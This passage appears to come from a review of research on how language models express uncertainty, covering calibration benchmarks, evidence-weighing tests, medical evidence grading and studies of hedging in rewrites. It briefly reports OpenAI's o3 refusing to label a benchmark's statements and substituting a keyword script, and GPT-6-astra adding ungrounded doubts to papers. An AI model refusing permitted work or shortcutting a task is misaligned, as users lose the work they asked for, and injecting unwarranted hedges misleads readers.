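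The method is better at finding wrong answers. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. For a fair comparison, they used ten answers from one model to calculate A and two answers from each of five models to calculate T. On average, T had the higher AUROC on every task. The largest gain, 0.15, was on factual questions that required combining several documents. On another set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

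They also looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest A, where the model hardly varied its answer. Wrong answers in this group had a significantly higher E than right ones, so comparing models catches some errors that repeated sampling misses. The comparison works best when there is only one right answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so disagreement between models on a summary is weak evidence that either is wrong.

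Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may share errors, which would make E too low. For the migraine drug, several assistants might have learned about the same flawed trials and all report a response rate of 50%. Their agreement would be good evidence that the trials reported 50%, but no evidence that the trials were right.

In an earlier study, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz and colleagues trained small probes on a model's internal activity to predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next word. They attributed uncertainty that the larger model did not share to the smaller model's lack of knowledge. The larger model can lack knowledge too, so some of the uncertainty the two models share may have the same cause.

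### Guessing how confident climate scientists are

The IPCC prints a confidence level after many of its findings, so researchers can test models against a large set of expert judgements. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with their levels from the Sixth Assessment Report. They removed the levels from 300 sentences and had models choose between low, medium, high and very high. GPT-4 chose correctly 44.3% of the time, or 47.0% after seeing one example of each level. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three people without expertise in climate science averaged about 36%.

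The models tended to rate low- and medium-confidence statements too highly, partly because the scale has no room to rate a low-confidence statement too low. Averaged over all statements, GPT-4's ratings without examples were only 0.04 of a level too high, so it must have rated some high-confidence statements too low. Cohere's Command-XL was 0.71 of a level too high on average, which is a clearer case of overconfidence.

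Some of the correct guesses may have come from memory. The IPCC published the volume on physical science before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the OpenAI models distinguished between the levels about twice as well in that volume as in the two later ones. Lacombe and colleagues think this strongly suggests recall, although the volumes also cover different topics.

Two years later, the same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without a search engine, 48.7%. With 300 statements, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points, so this is not clearly better than GPT-4's 47.0%. A much smaller language model, which the researchers trained on the other 7,794 statements, reached 53.7%.

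Longer reasoning again did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time without reasoning and 45.0% with a small amount, but only 35.7% when it could use up to 768 tokens. With the largest allowance, it was back at 41.7%. Its ratings also became more overconfident as the reasoning grew, at least up to a few hundred tokens. On a second test, which used cancer researchers' classifications of 1,053 substances and exposures, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

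OpenAI's o3 model first refused to label all 300 statements, then wrote a short program that labeled them by keyword. The program chose "high" confidence for sentences that contained "very likely" and "low" for those that contained "unlikely". It was right 40.7% of the time, which is better than the non-experts, but its rule confuses likelihood with confidence. The IPCC keeps the two separate, since scientists can have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

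When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the IPCC's reports are online, so a search could have found the original sentence with its confidence level printed at the end. The researchers describe no check that would rule this out. An assistant that looks up and repeats the experts' rating is still useful, but only for claims that already have a published rating.

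Even a perfect score would not show that a model can separate evidence from agreement, because the IPCC's confidence level combines the two. The highest realistic score is also unclear, because Lacombe and colleagues did not test climate scientists, and two teams following the IPCC's guidance could choose different levels for the same finding.

### Weighing experimental results

Igoe and colleagues partly remove the memory problem by giving models the evidence. Their biology test, EDB-Bio, covers about 96,000 hypotheses in three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. For each hypothesis, a model gets up to 16 results from related experiments before stating the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers withhold the result that directly tests the hypothesis and use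 it to score the forecast.

They score the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the hypothesis turns out to be supported and 0 if not. Always saying 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 significantly beat. Their AUROC, which here is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen supported hypothesis above a randomly chosen unsupported one, was 0.737 and 0.752 respectively.

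A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose half of the hypotheses are supported, and a model gives 0.3 to every supported one and 0.1 to every unsupported one. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1, but the Brier score is (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25, the same as for giving every hypothesis 0.5. The real models had a milder version of this problem, because their probabilities were too low overall. Telling them that half of the hypotheses were true improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

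The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If the correct probability given the evidence is q and a model states p, the expected score for that forecast is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q. The first term does not depend on the model. It is largest when q is 0.5, so even a perfect forecaster would expect to score 0.25 on a fair coin.

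This is why EDB-Bio scores depend on both the strength of the evidence and the skill of the model. If the 16 results barely bear on the hypothesis, q is near 0.5 and every forecaster scores badly. If the results are decisive but the model misreads them, p is far from q and the score is also bad. Nobody knows q for these hypotheses, so we can't tell how much of a bad score comes from weak evidence and how much from poor judgement. A model's knowledge of biology also affects its forecast, since it would assign the hypothesis some probability even without the results.

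Igoe and colleagues can partly remove the effect of the starting opinion by looking at how far each new result moves the forecast. They measure this with the weight of evidence, which is the change in log odds:

w = 10 log₁₀ (new odds / old odds).

The unit of w is the deciban. If a result raises a model's probability from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4, and w is about 6 decibans.

They then compared these movements with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Every model overreacted. The worst was a Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, whose movements were about eight times too large on the log scale. When such a model moves from 50% to 80%, the evidence on average justifies a move to only about 54%. The frontier models overreacted less. Their stated probabilities could still be too low, because a model that starts far too low can move too far with each result and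 still end up below the right figure.

The order of the results also mattered, although it should not. When a supporting result appeared together with a matching one that pointed the other way, the untrained Qwen3 model's movement differed by 7.5 decibans from the sum of the two separate movements.

Training the same Qwen3 model to improve its score reduced many of these faults. The version with the best overall results had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, better than either frontier model, but it still overreacted considerably. Another version, trained to state a probability without reasoning first, came closest to adjusting its probability by the right amount. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank the hypotheses did not. They note that calibration may have carried over because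 exactly half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that had learned to stay near 50% would look well calibrated in all three.

Part of the study comes closer to testing judgement of the evidence itself. Biologists ranked the types of result by their relevance to each hypothesis, and the researchers checked whether the models gave more weight to the more relevant ones. Even for the trained version that followed this ranking best, the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements that the biologists considered more relevant.

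The study also tested whether models could choose the experiment that would most reduce their uncertainty. When prompted to choose directly, the best model gained 0.062 bits of information from its first experiment, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. The researchers then used their trained model's probabilities to calculate the expected gain from each experiment and picked the highest, which gained 0.155 bits. Asking the trained model to choose directly worked no better than asking the others, so its good probabilities helped only when the researchers used them to calculate the expected gains.

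### Putting known numbers into words

An assistant that has the right numbers must also put them into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood, cancer or an allergic reaction. Each model had to describe the event with one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms, and the prediction with one of seven terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". A list centred on 0.5 with little spread should therefore get "about as likely as not" and a term expressing certainty. This test comes closest to checking whether a model can report two kinds of uncertainty separately.

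The researchers varied the most probable value and a second number, k, that acts like the amount of data behind the estimate. Models scored higher if they used stronger terms for larger values, and lower if they left some terms unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time it saw the same list, so its low uncertainty score was not due to random variation. Giving the models the most probable value and k directly did not help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

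However, the test makes the models look worse than they are. Even with the smallest k, the estimates in a list had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would be an odd description of any of these predictions. A model that used only two of the seven terms, in perfect order, would score log 2 / log 7 = 0.36 under one of the two penalties that the researchers define. The models mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", and some of that caution may have been reasonable, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge.

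They also scored the models against the actual spread of the estimates instead of k. GPT-5.4's score for uncertainty rose to 0.57, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.33 to 0.54. The gap between the two tasks is still large, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers define uncertainty.

For likelihood, GPT-5.4's choices also matched published meanings of the terms, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other models, most of them smaller, had average errors of 24 to 41 points. A large model may therefore be able to use the IPCC's likelihood terms properly when it already has the numbers and a fixed list of words. The study did not test whether it does so in ordinary conversation.

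### A separate grade for the evidence

A commercial product already reports the strength of the evidence separately from the answer. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, announced EvidenceGrade in July 2026 (OpenEvidence, 2026). EvidenceGrade gives each suitable answer a letter grade for the quality of the studies it cites. The company says it extends the GRADE system to the many clinical questions that have no formal review, and complements such reviews.

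The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, explained the process in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether the question is suitable for grading. It then scores the papers it has found for quality, certainty and relevance, and a model weighs the design of the studies, their consistency and precision, and how directly they apply to the question. The letters mean roughly:

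| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable study designs for the question, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Weaker designs, expert opinion, or better studies with several serious problems |
| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
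| U | No grade possible |

The letter grade does not show how likely a treatment is to help the patient. If large, careful trials show that one migraine drug works for half of patients and another for one in twenty, the evidence on both drugs could earn an A. The grade also does not report expert disagreement separately, although experts' views affect it. A strong guideline recommendation can earn an A, and expert opinion alone usually earns a C.

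The letter also doesn't show whether the answer describes the studies correctly. Trip Database's *from grade to asktrip evaluating evidence and evaluating answers* (2026), written by the operators of another medical search engine, points out that an answer can be incomplete even if the evidence behind it is sound. An answer could earn an A and still misreport the response rate in an excellent trial. The assistant relies less on memory when it searches for papers, but it can still overlook or misread one. A single letter is also hard to interpret when an answer covers several outcomes, which GRADE reviewers would rate separately.

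There seems to be no published independent test of the grades. Existing studies look at OpenEvidence's answers, and most or all of them predate the grades. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven such studies, found that the system avoided invented citations and did best on questions covered by guidelines, but that its accuracy varied in complex cases. Vishwanath and Oermann (2025), who tested OpenEvidence and another clinical system, note that such tools are rarely evaluated independently. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports a heated dispute over a study in which general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence on benchmarks.

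A test of the grades would be fairly simple to design. The competing company iatroX suggests, in *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, that reviewers trained in GRADE work through the same questions and compare their ratings with the product's. The reviewers should not see the product's grades first, since those could influence their own.

### A test of all three kinds in one answer

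Small models improved considerably when researchers trained them to recognise their own limits or weigh experimental results. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from what developers reward, and these studies don't show that models are incapable of distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty. But a model that does well on one task may do badly on another, as GPT-5.4 did with likelihood and uncertainty. No model was given all of the tests, so we don't know whether a model that recognises its own limits also judges evidence well. None of the tests asks for a single answer that gives the model's confidence in its memory, the strength of the evidence and the chance of the outcome, with each scored separately.

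Such a test could change one part of a question at a time and check that only the matching part of the answer changes. In the migraine example, the assistant starts with 0.9 for its memory, 0.8 for the trials and a response rate of 50% if both are right. Three separate changes would have these effects:

| Change | What the assistant should revise | New overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the trial reports, which match its memory | Model confidence, from 0.9 to 1 | 0.46 |
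| It learns of a flaw in the trials | Evidence strength, from 0.8 to perhaps 0.5 | 0.39 |
| The trials found a response rate of 40% instead of 50% | Outcome chance if the trials are right, from 50% to 40% | 0.372 |

The overall probability changes from its original 0.444 every time, so a model that revised only this figure could look sensible without knowing why it should change. It would be a better sign of understanding if the model lowered its rating of the evidence in response to the flaw in the trials but kept its confidence in its memory at 0.9.

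Evidence strength would be the hardest of the three parts to score. Researchers can check the model's memory against the trial reports and apply the Brier score to its confidence in that memory. They can compare its estimated chance of the outcome with the results in a large group of patients. Evidence strength has no known correct answers to compare against, and the best available substitute is probably a panel of trained reviewers, who will sometimes disagree. Invented trials would avoid this problem, because the researchers would know exactly which flaws they had put in. But they would have to train the model on the invented reports before they could test its memory of them.

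## How confusing the kinds produces misleading hedges and false certainty

An assistant can get the trial results right and still mislead the migraine patient about where the doubt lies. A misleading hedge reports doubt where there is none, or places it in the wrong kind of uncertainty. False certainty is a statement firmer than the model's confidence, the evidence or the outcome chance allows. Both often come from mistaking one kind of uncertainty for another:

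| Confusion | Faulty answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model doubt reported as scientific doubt | "Experts are unsure how many patients respond." | "I don't remember the trial results clearly, so please look them up." |
| Scientific doubt reported as model doubt | "About half of patients respond, but I may be wrong." | "The trials found that about half of patients respond, but they may have been too favourable." |
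| Chance taken for weak evidence | "Results vary, so nobody knows whether it works." | "It works for about half of patients, and nobody can tell in advance which half." |
| Strong evidence taken for a sure outcome | "It is proven, so it will work for you." | "Good trials show that it works for about half of patients, so it may not work for you." |
| Fluent recall taken for strong evidence | "Trials have firmly established that half of patients respond." | "I remember a figure of one half, but I haven't checked how good the trials were." |

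Each repair corrects a single mistake. A full answer would also have to mention the other doubts that apply.

### Doubt in the assistant and doubt in the science

An assistant that half-remembers a trial and says "Experts are unsure how many patients respond" is making a claim about neurologists that it has no grounds for, since they may all know the result. In the migraine example, reading the trial reports would show whether the patient's chance of responding is 46% or 30%. But a patient who believes that experts are unsure will reasonably assume that the reports can't help, and so has no reason to look them up.

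When a fact is settled, an assistant that makes the same mistake reports a dispute that doesn't exist. For example, an assistant that can't remember which cranial nerve is the trigeminal might write that "anatomists number the nerves differently". Ren and colleagues saw something similar when models that couldn't answer a question about a deleted Wikipedia joke called the question vague.

The opposite mistake is easy to make because "I may be wrong" is true of almost every answer. It leads the patient to check the assistant's memory instead of the quality of the trials. Suppose they look up the trials and find that half of the patients did respond. That removes the doubt the assistant voiced, so the patient will probably settle on 50%. But the check has shown only that the assistant remembered the trials correctly, and the right figure is still 46%. The gap would be larger with worse trials.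 If the probability that the trials give the true rate were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the right figure would be 36%, but the same check would still leave the patient believing 50%.

### Variable results and proven drugs

Saying a drug's "results vary" is ambiguous. It can mean that the drug helps some patients and not others, or that trials disagree about the response rate, with one finding 50% and another 20%. Only disagreement between trials is a reason to doubt the response rate.

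Suppose a well-run trial treats 1,000 patients and 500 of them respond. The 95% confidence interval for the response rate is narrow, about 47% to 53%, even though the patients' results vary about as much as they could. Nobody knows whether the drug will work for a particular patient, and another trial of the same kind wouldn't settle that. But an answer saying that nobody knows whether the drug works would be false, and someone who believed it might put off treatment to wait for research that already exists.

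An assistant that promises success because the drug is "proven" makes the reverse error. Researchers usually show that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo. If 50% of patients respond to the drug and 25% respond to the placebo, a large trial can show beyond reasonable doubt that the drug works, even though half the patients who take it don't respond. Further trials would make researchers more certain of the 50% response rate but wouldn't raise it.

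Medicine's standard phrases can encourage this error. When the evidence is strong, GRADE's wording has no hedge, as in "The drug reduces migraine days", and a patient could take that as a promise. Hedged sentences have the same problem because "probably" in GRADE and "likely" in IPCC reports mean different things. Stating the response rate in the same sentence as the strength of the evidence avoids both problems.

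### Fluent recall and confident answers

A model may give the same answer every time, with equally high confidence, whether it learned the result of an excellent trial or learned from thousands of web pages that repeated the result of a bad one. In the migraine example, raising the assistant's confidence in its memory from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the overall probability only from 0.444 to 0.458, because the doubt about the trials remains. An assistant that treated easy recall as a sign of good evidence would ignore that doubt and tell the patient 50%.

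The patient can't see how the model reached its answer and has to rely on the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often models hedge unprompted, and found that they hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the absence of a hedge was still little reassurance. The strength of the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing.

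Some of the questions left out a detail that the models needed, and the models either asked for it or answered without it. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong. Similarly, an assistant asked about "the new migraine drug" could pick a drug and fluently recall its trials without telling the patient that it had picked one.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review earlier research with similar findings. Ulmer and colleagues found that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Harsha and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their explanations, and the answers averaged 94% regardless of how good the explanations were.

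An audit in BMJ Open found the same confident tone in answers about health. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues collected 250 answers from Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok to questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that the chatbots answered with confidence and few caveats, and declined only twice. The researchers classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional advice. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

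The raters also looked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as equals regardless of the evidence. False balance is a misleading hedge because it implies that experts disagree when they don't, though it can look like caution. A chatbot can therefore be too certain about one claim and too even-handed about another in the same answer.

The chatbots in the audit are now nearly two years old. The researchers also designed the questions to push them towards misinformation, which they accept may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Newer chatbots may do better, but the evidence is limited. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers four chatbots and one type of wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44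 answers, but in none of the 22 from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity.

### Hedges copied from training text

A hedge can also appear when neither the model nor the science is uncertain, because training text is full of conventional modesty. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small model trained from scratch only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. Officials in these texts often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer.

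The researchers first checked whether the model had learned any history. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability, on 92 descriptions of real events and 92 of invented ones. The average was 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. It was highest, at 133, when a description attached an invented deed to a real event, such as a poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying after passing a real examination. The model's probabilities therefore contained some information about which events had happened.

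The model's wording did not reflect that information. Chen and colleagues asked it familiar and unfamiliar types of question, and found expressions of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to the familiar ones but only 3.5% of its answers to the unfamiliar ones. This is probably because the familiar questions resembled the exchanges in which officials used the modest formulas, while the unfamiliar questions gave the model no such example to copy. When asked about Bitcoin, the model described the jade that ancient nobles presented at court.

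Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven other models. Four English models hedged at roughly the same low rate on both types of question. Three Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, hardly hedged at all. No model hedged significantly more when the question was unfamiliar.

These models have between 110 million and 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. None had gone through the later training where people or programs rate a model's answers, which can teach it to admit ignorance. The study is therefore evidence about where hedges come from before that training, and can't show how ChatGPT or Claude hedge now. The researchers detected doubt only by counting keywords. The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% comes from seven stages of a single training run, so the measurements are not independent, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. Their claim that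 the conventions of the training text "entirely" determine how often a model hedges is stronger than this evidence supports.

Scientific prose has stock phrases, such as "these results suggest" and "further research is needed". If an assistant copied one of them into an answer about a settled fact, it would imply scientific doubt that doesn't exist. "Evidence suggests that the trigeminal is the fifth cranial nerve" sounds careful, but it would lead a student to think that anatomists were still working on the question.

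### Stronger claims in abstracts

Training text can also contain too few hedges. Many journals charge for the full article but show the abstract for free, so a model may have learned about a trial only from its abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) examined whether claims are firmer in abstracts than in the rest of the article.

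Thelwall gave complete articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. About 14,100 articles received all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the other two, the humanities and social sciences journals, the three sections had similar ratings. In the healthcare journal, the abstract had the highest average.

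For the migraine drug, an abstract might report that half of the patients responded, while the discussion adds that the trial lasted only twelve weeks and excluded people with other illnesses. A model that learned only the abstract could recall the response rate perfectly without having seen the reasons to doubt it. Thelwall, following the linguist Ken Hyland, distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim, how firmly the authors word it, and how widely other researchers accept it. An abstract shows the wording but may give little sign of how strong the evidence is or how widely the claim is accepted.

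Thelwall infers that firm abstracts lead to overconfident assistants. The study did not test this by comparing an assistant given only abstracts with one given full articles. All the articles came from one publisher, and one model produced all the ratings. Thelwall sees no need for human ratings because the question is how a model interprets the text. That is reasonable, but another model might interpret it differently.

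### Hedges lost in rewriting

A model can drop a source's correct hedge when it rewords the sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* with five models, most of them smaller, low-priced versions. The models paraphrased 397 findings from research papers and rewrote them as news for The New York Times. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients.

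Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with the original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as no difference. The table shows the share of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
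|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, paraphrased | 37.5% | 48.1% | 60.2% | 43.1% | 64.0% |
| Finding, as news | 44.3% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 57.7% | 69.3% |
| X-ray sentence, paraphrased | 25.8% | 29.1% | 24.3% | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| X-ray sentence, simplified for patients | 12.5% | 20.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Average | 30.0% | 43.0% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 49.4% |

Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In research findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama each raised and lowered it about equally often. In X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

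One original concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku's paraphrase was that they had "significantly reduced" it. In another case, the paraphrase changed "appears to be" to "is" in a claim that culture and peer influence are a factor in antibiotic prescribing.

Four of the five models changed the certainty less often when they simplified X-ray sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them. This may be because the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, while the paraphrasing prompt included only an instruction to write a one-sentence paraphrase. But even the best model changed the certainty of one in eight simplified sentences, and a patient who reads only the simplified version cannot tell which sentences were affected.

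The losses can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own text. Over several paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small collections of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The same might happen to a report that one program summarises, another translates and a third turns into a patient letter, although each model in these tests only repeated a single task on its own text.

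Many of these changes are small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The judge also makes mistakes. In an early check on 100 pairs of sentences designed to be equally certain, it consistently rated 13 pairs as different in certainty. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed with each other too. The judge's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were, so its ratings are a usable measure of how certain a sentence sounds.

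Larger models did better in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, about as many as its smallest version, and lowered the certainty twice as often as it raised it. On X-ray sentences, however, its changes nearly always raised the certainty. Readers therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that a model always overstates certainty.

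Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported each research finding, and the answers had no meaningful correlation with how the models changed the finding's certainty when rewriting it. The new wording therefore doesn't appear to reflect the model's own confidence. They suggest that the models may have learned the habits of science journalism, or that training may have rewarded decisive answers, but their experiments don't establish the cause. Shorter rewrites were more likely to overstate findings, since hedges take up words, but certainty also rose in many rewrites about as long as the original.

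Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original degree of certainty reduced the problem but did not solve it. On average, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the models no longer raised certainty much more often than they lowered it. By the same measure, human journalists had altered the certainty of 23.9% of these findings, although they had not worked from the same instructions.

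### Hedges added without grounds

Some recent models add doubts that the source does not contain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. In the main prompt, they told the models that the paper was going to a leading conference and asked for a version that would survive peer review. The models saw each paragraph without the rest of the paper.

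A separate model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph, including new limitations, vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings", and statements that the results "do not establish" something. It also checked whether each original claim survived, was softened or was retracted. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or narrower, and as retracted if the rewrite described it as false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

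| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, revised for review | The same, polished only | Claims softened for review | Claims retracted for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 0.03 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 12% | 0.4% |

The original paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the originals under both prompts, while GPT-6-astra added more than 20 times as many when it revised for review. The increase began with GPT-5.4 and was clear from GPT-5.5 onwards.

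The wording of the request made a large difference. GPT-6-astra added the most qualifications when asked to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise, and even Claude Opus 5.5 added some. A request to maximise the paper's chances of acceptance had a much smaller effect. When asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6-astra still added about 80% as many qualifications as it did for peer review. If assistants behave the same way with medical questions, a patient who adds "please make sure this is accurate" could get an answer that expresses more doubt about the same trials.

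The models went further when they criticised their own text. Liao and colleagues had them review the paragraph and then revise it in response. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. The reviews contained no new evidence, so a model could raise a doubt in its review and then treat that doubt as a flaw in the research when it revised the paragraph.

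Many of GPT-6-astra's retractions were justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from rewrites in which the model had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that the model had retracted 18 of them. Both considered 13 of those retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and they did not reach a shared verdict on the other four. None of the 18 was a claim that both students thought the paper supported. A model can therefore be right to doubt a claim even when the paragraph it is given gives no reason to, because authors sometimes overstate their results.

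GPT-6-astra also made some unnecessary changes. One paper had used readability scores to confirm that summaries in the journal eLife simplify the research more than other summaries do. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The model had seen only one paragraph of the paper, but it presented the gap in its own knowledge as a limit of the research. An assistant makes the same mistake if it hasn't read the trials and tells the migraine patient that experts are unsure.

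The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The students checked 60 of the qualifications, including 24 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification was accurate but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the claim was already limited.

AI reviewers rewarded the ungrounded qualifications anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave higher scores to the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to the polished ones. When another model deleted only the ungrounded qualifications, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 on a ten-point scale. Part of the drop may reflect the loss of other content, since longer deletions were followed by larger drops. But developers who trained a writing model on such scores could end up teaching it to add hedges that readers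 don't need.

Redundant hedges can still change what readers believe about the research. Four PhD students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs, with each student seeing either the polished version or the one that addressed a reviewer's concerns. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 in the polished versions and 3.38 in the others, even though the authors and experiments were the same and only the model's wording had changed. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and the versions differed in more than their hedges.

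## What readers take from "I'm not sure", "it's not clear" and "there is a chance"

The students who read GPT-6-astra's defensive rewrites mistook its hedges for the authors' own doubts. A migraine patient could just as easily mistake the source of an assistant's doubt. "I'm not sure how many patients respond" is about the assistant's knowledge, "it's not clear how many patients respond" is about the scientific evidence, and "there is a chance that you'll respond" is about the patient's outcome. People hear some difference between such phrases, but it is often small. In one experiment, when an AI said "I'm not sure" about medical questions, readers attributed the uncertainty to the question or the available information more often than to the AI.

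### "I'm 80% sure" and "there's an 80% chance"

In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) compared two kinds of phrases across six studies. They expected people to say "I'm 80% sure" or "I'm fairly confident" when they lack knowledge, and "I think there's an 80% chance" when an outcome seems random.

Coders who did not know the hypothesis classified 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of New York Times articles by what each was about. Speakers used words like "chance" and "likely" in 71% of statements about the future, but in about 45% of those about the past or present. They used them in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and in 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source. Speakers used "sure", "confident" or "certain" in 62% of statements where the doubt seemed to come from their own lack of knowledge.

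The pattern was weaker when people had to choose between the phrases. In one study, 154 students chose the phrase that sounded more natural for events such as getting good grades or finding life on other planets, and rated how knowable and how random each event was. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability raised the share who chose "sure" by only about 3 percentage points, and each extra point of randomness lowered it by about 2. Students who chose "sure" also gave a higher average probability than those who chose "chance" (75% versus 53%). In a follow-up with 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives said "sure" more often about their own future, but not significantly more often about events in the wider world.

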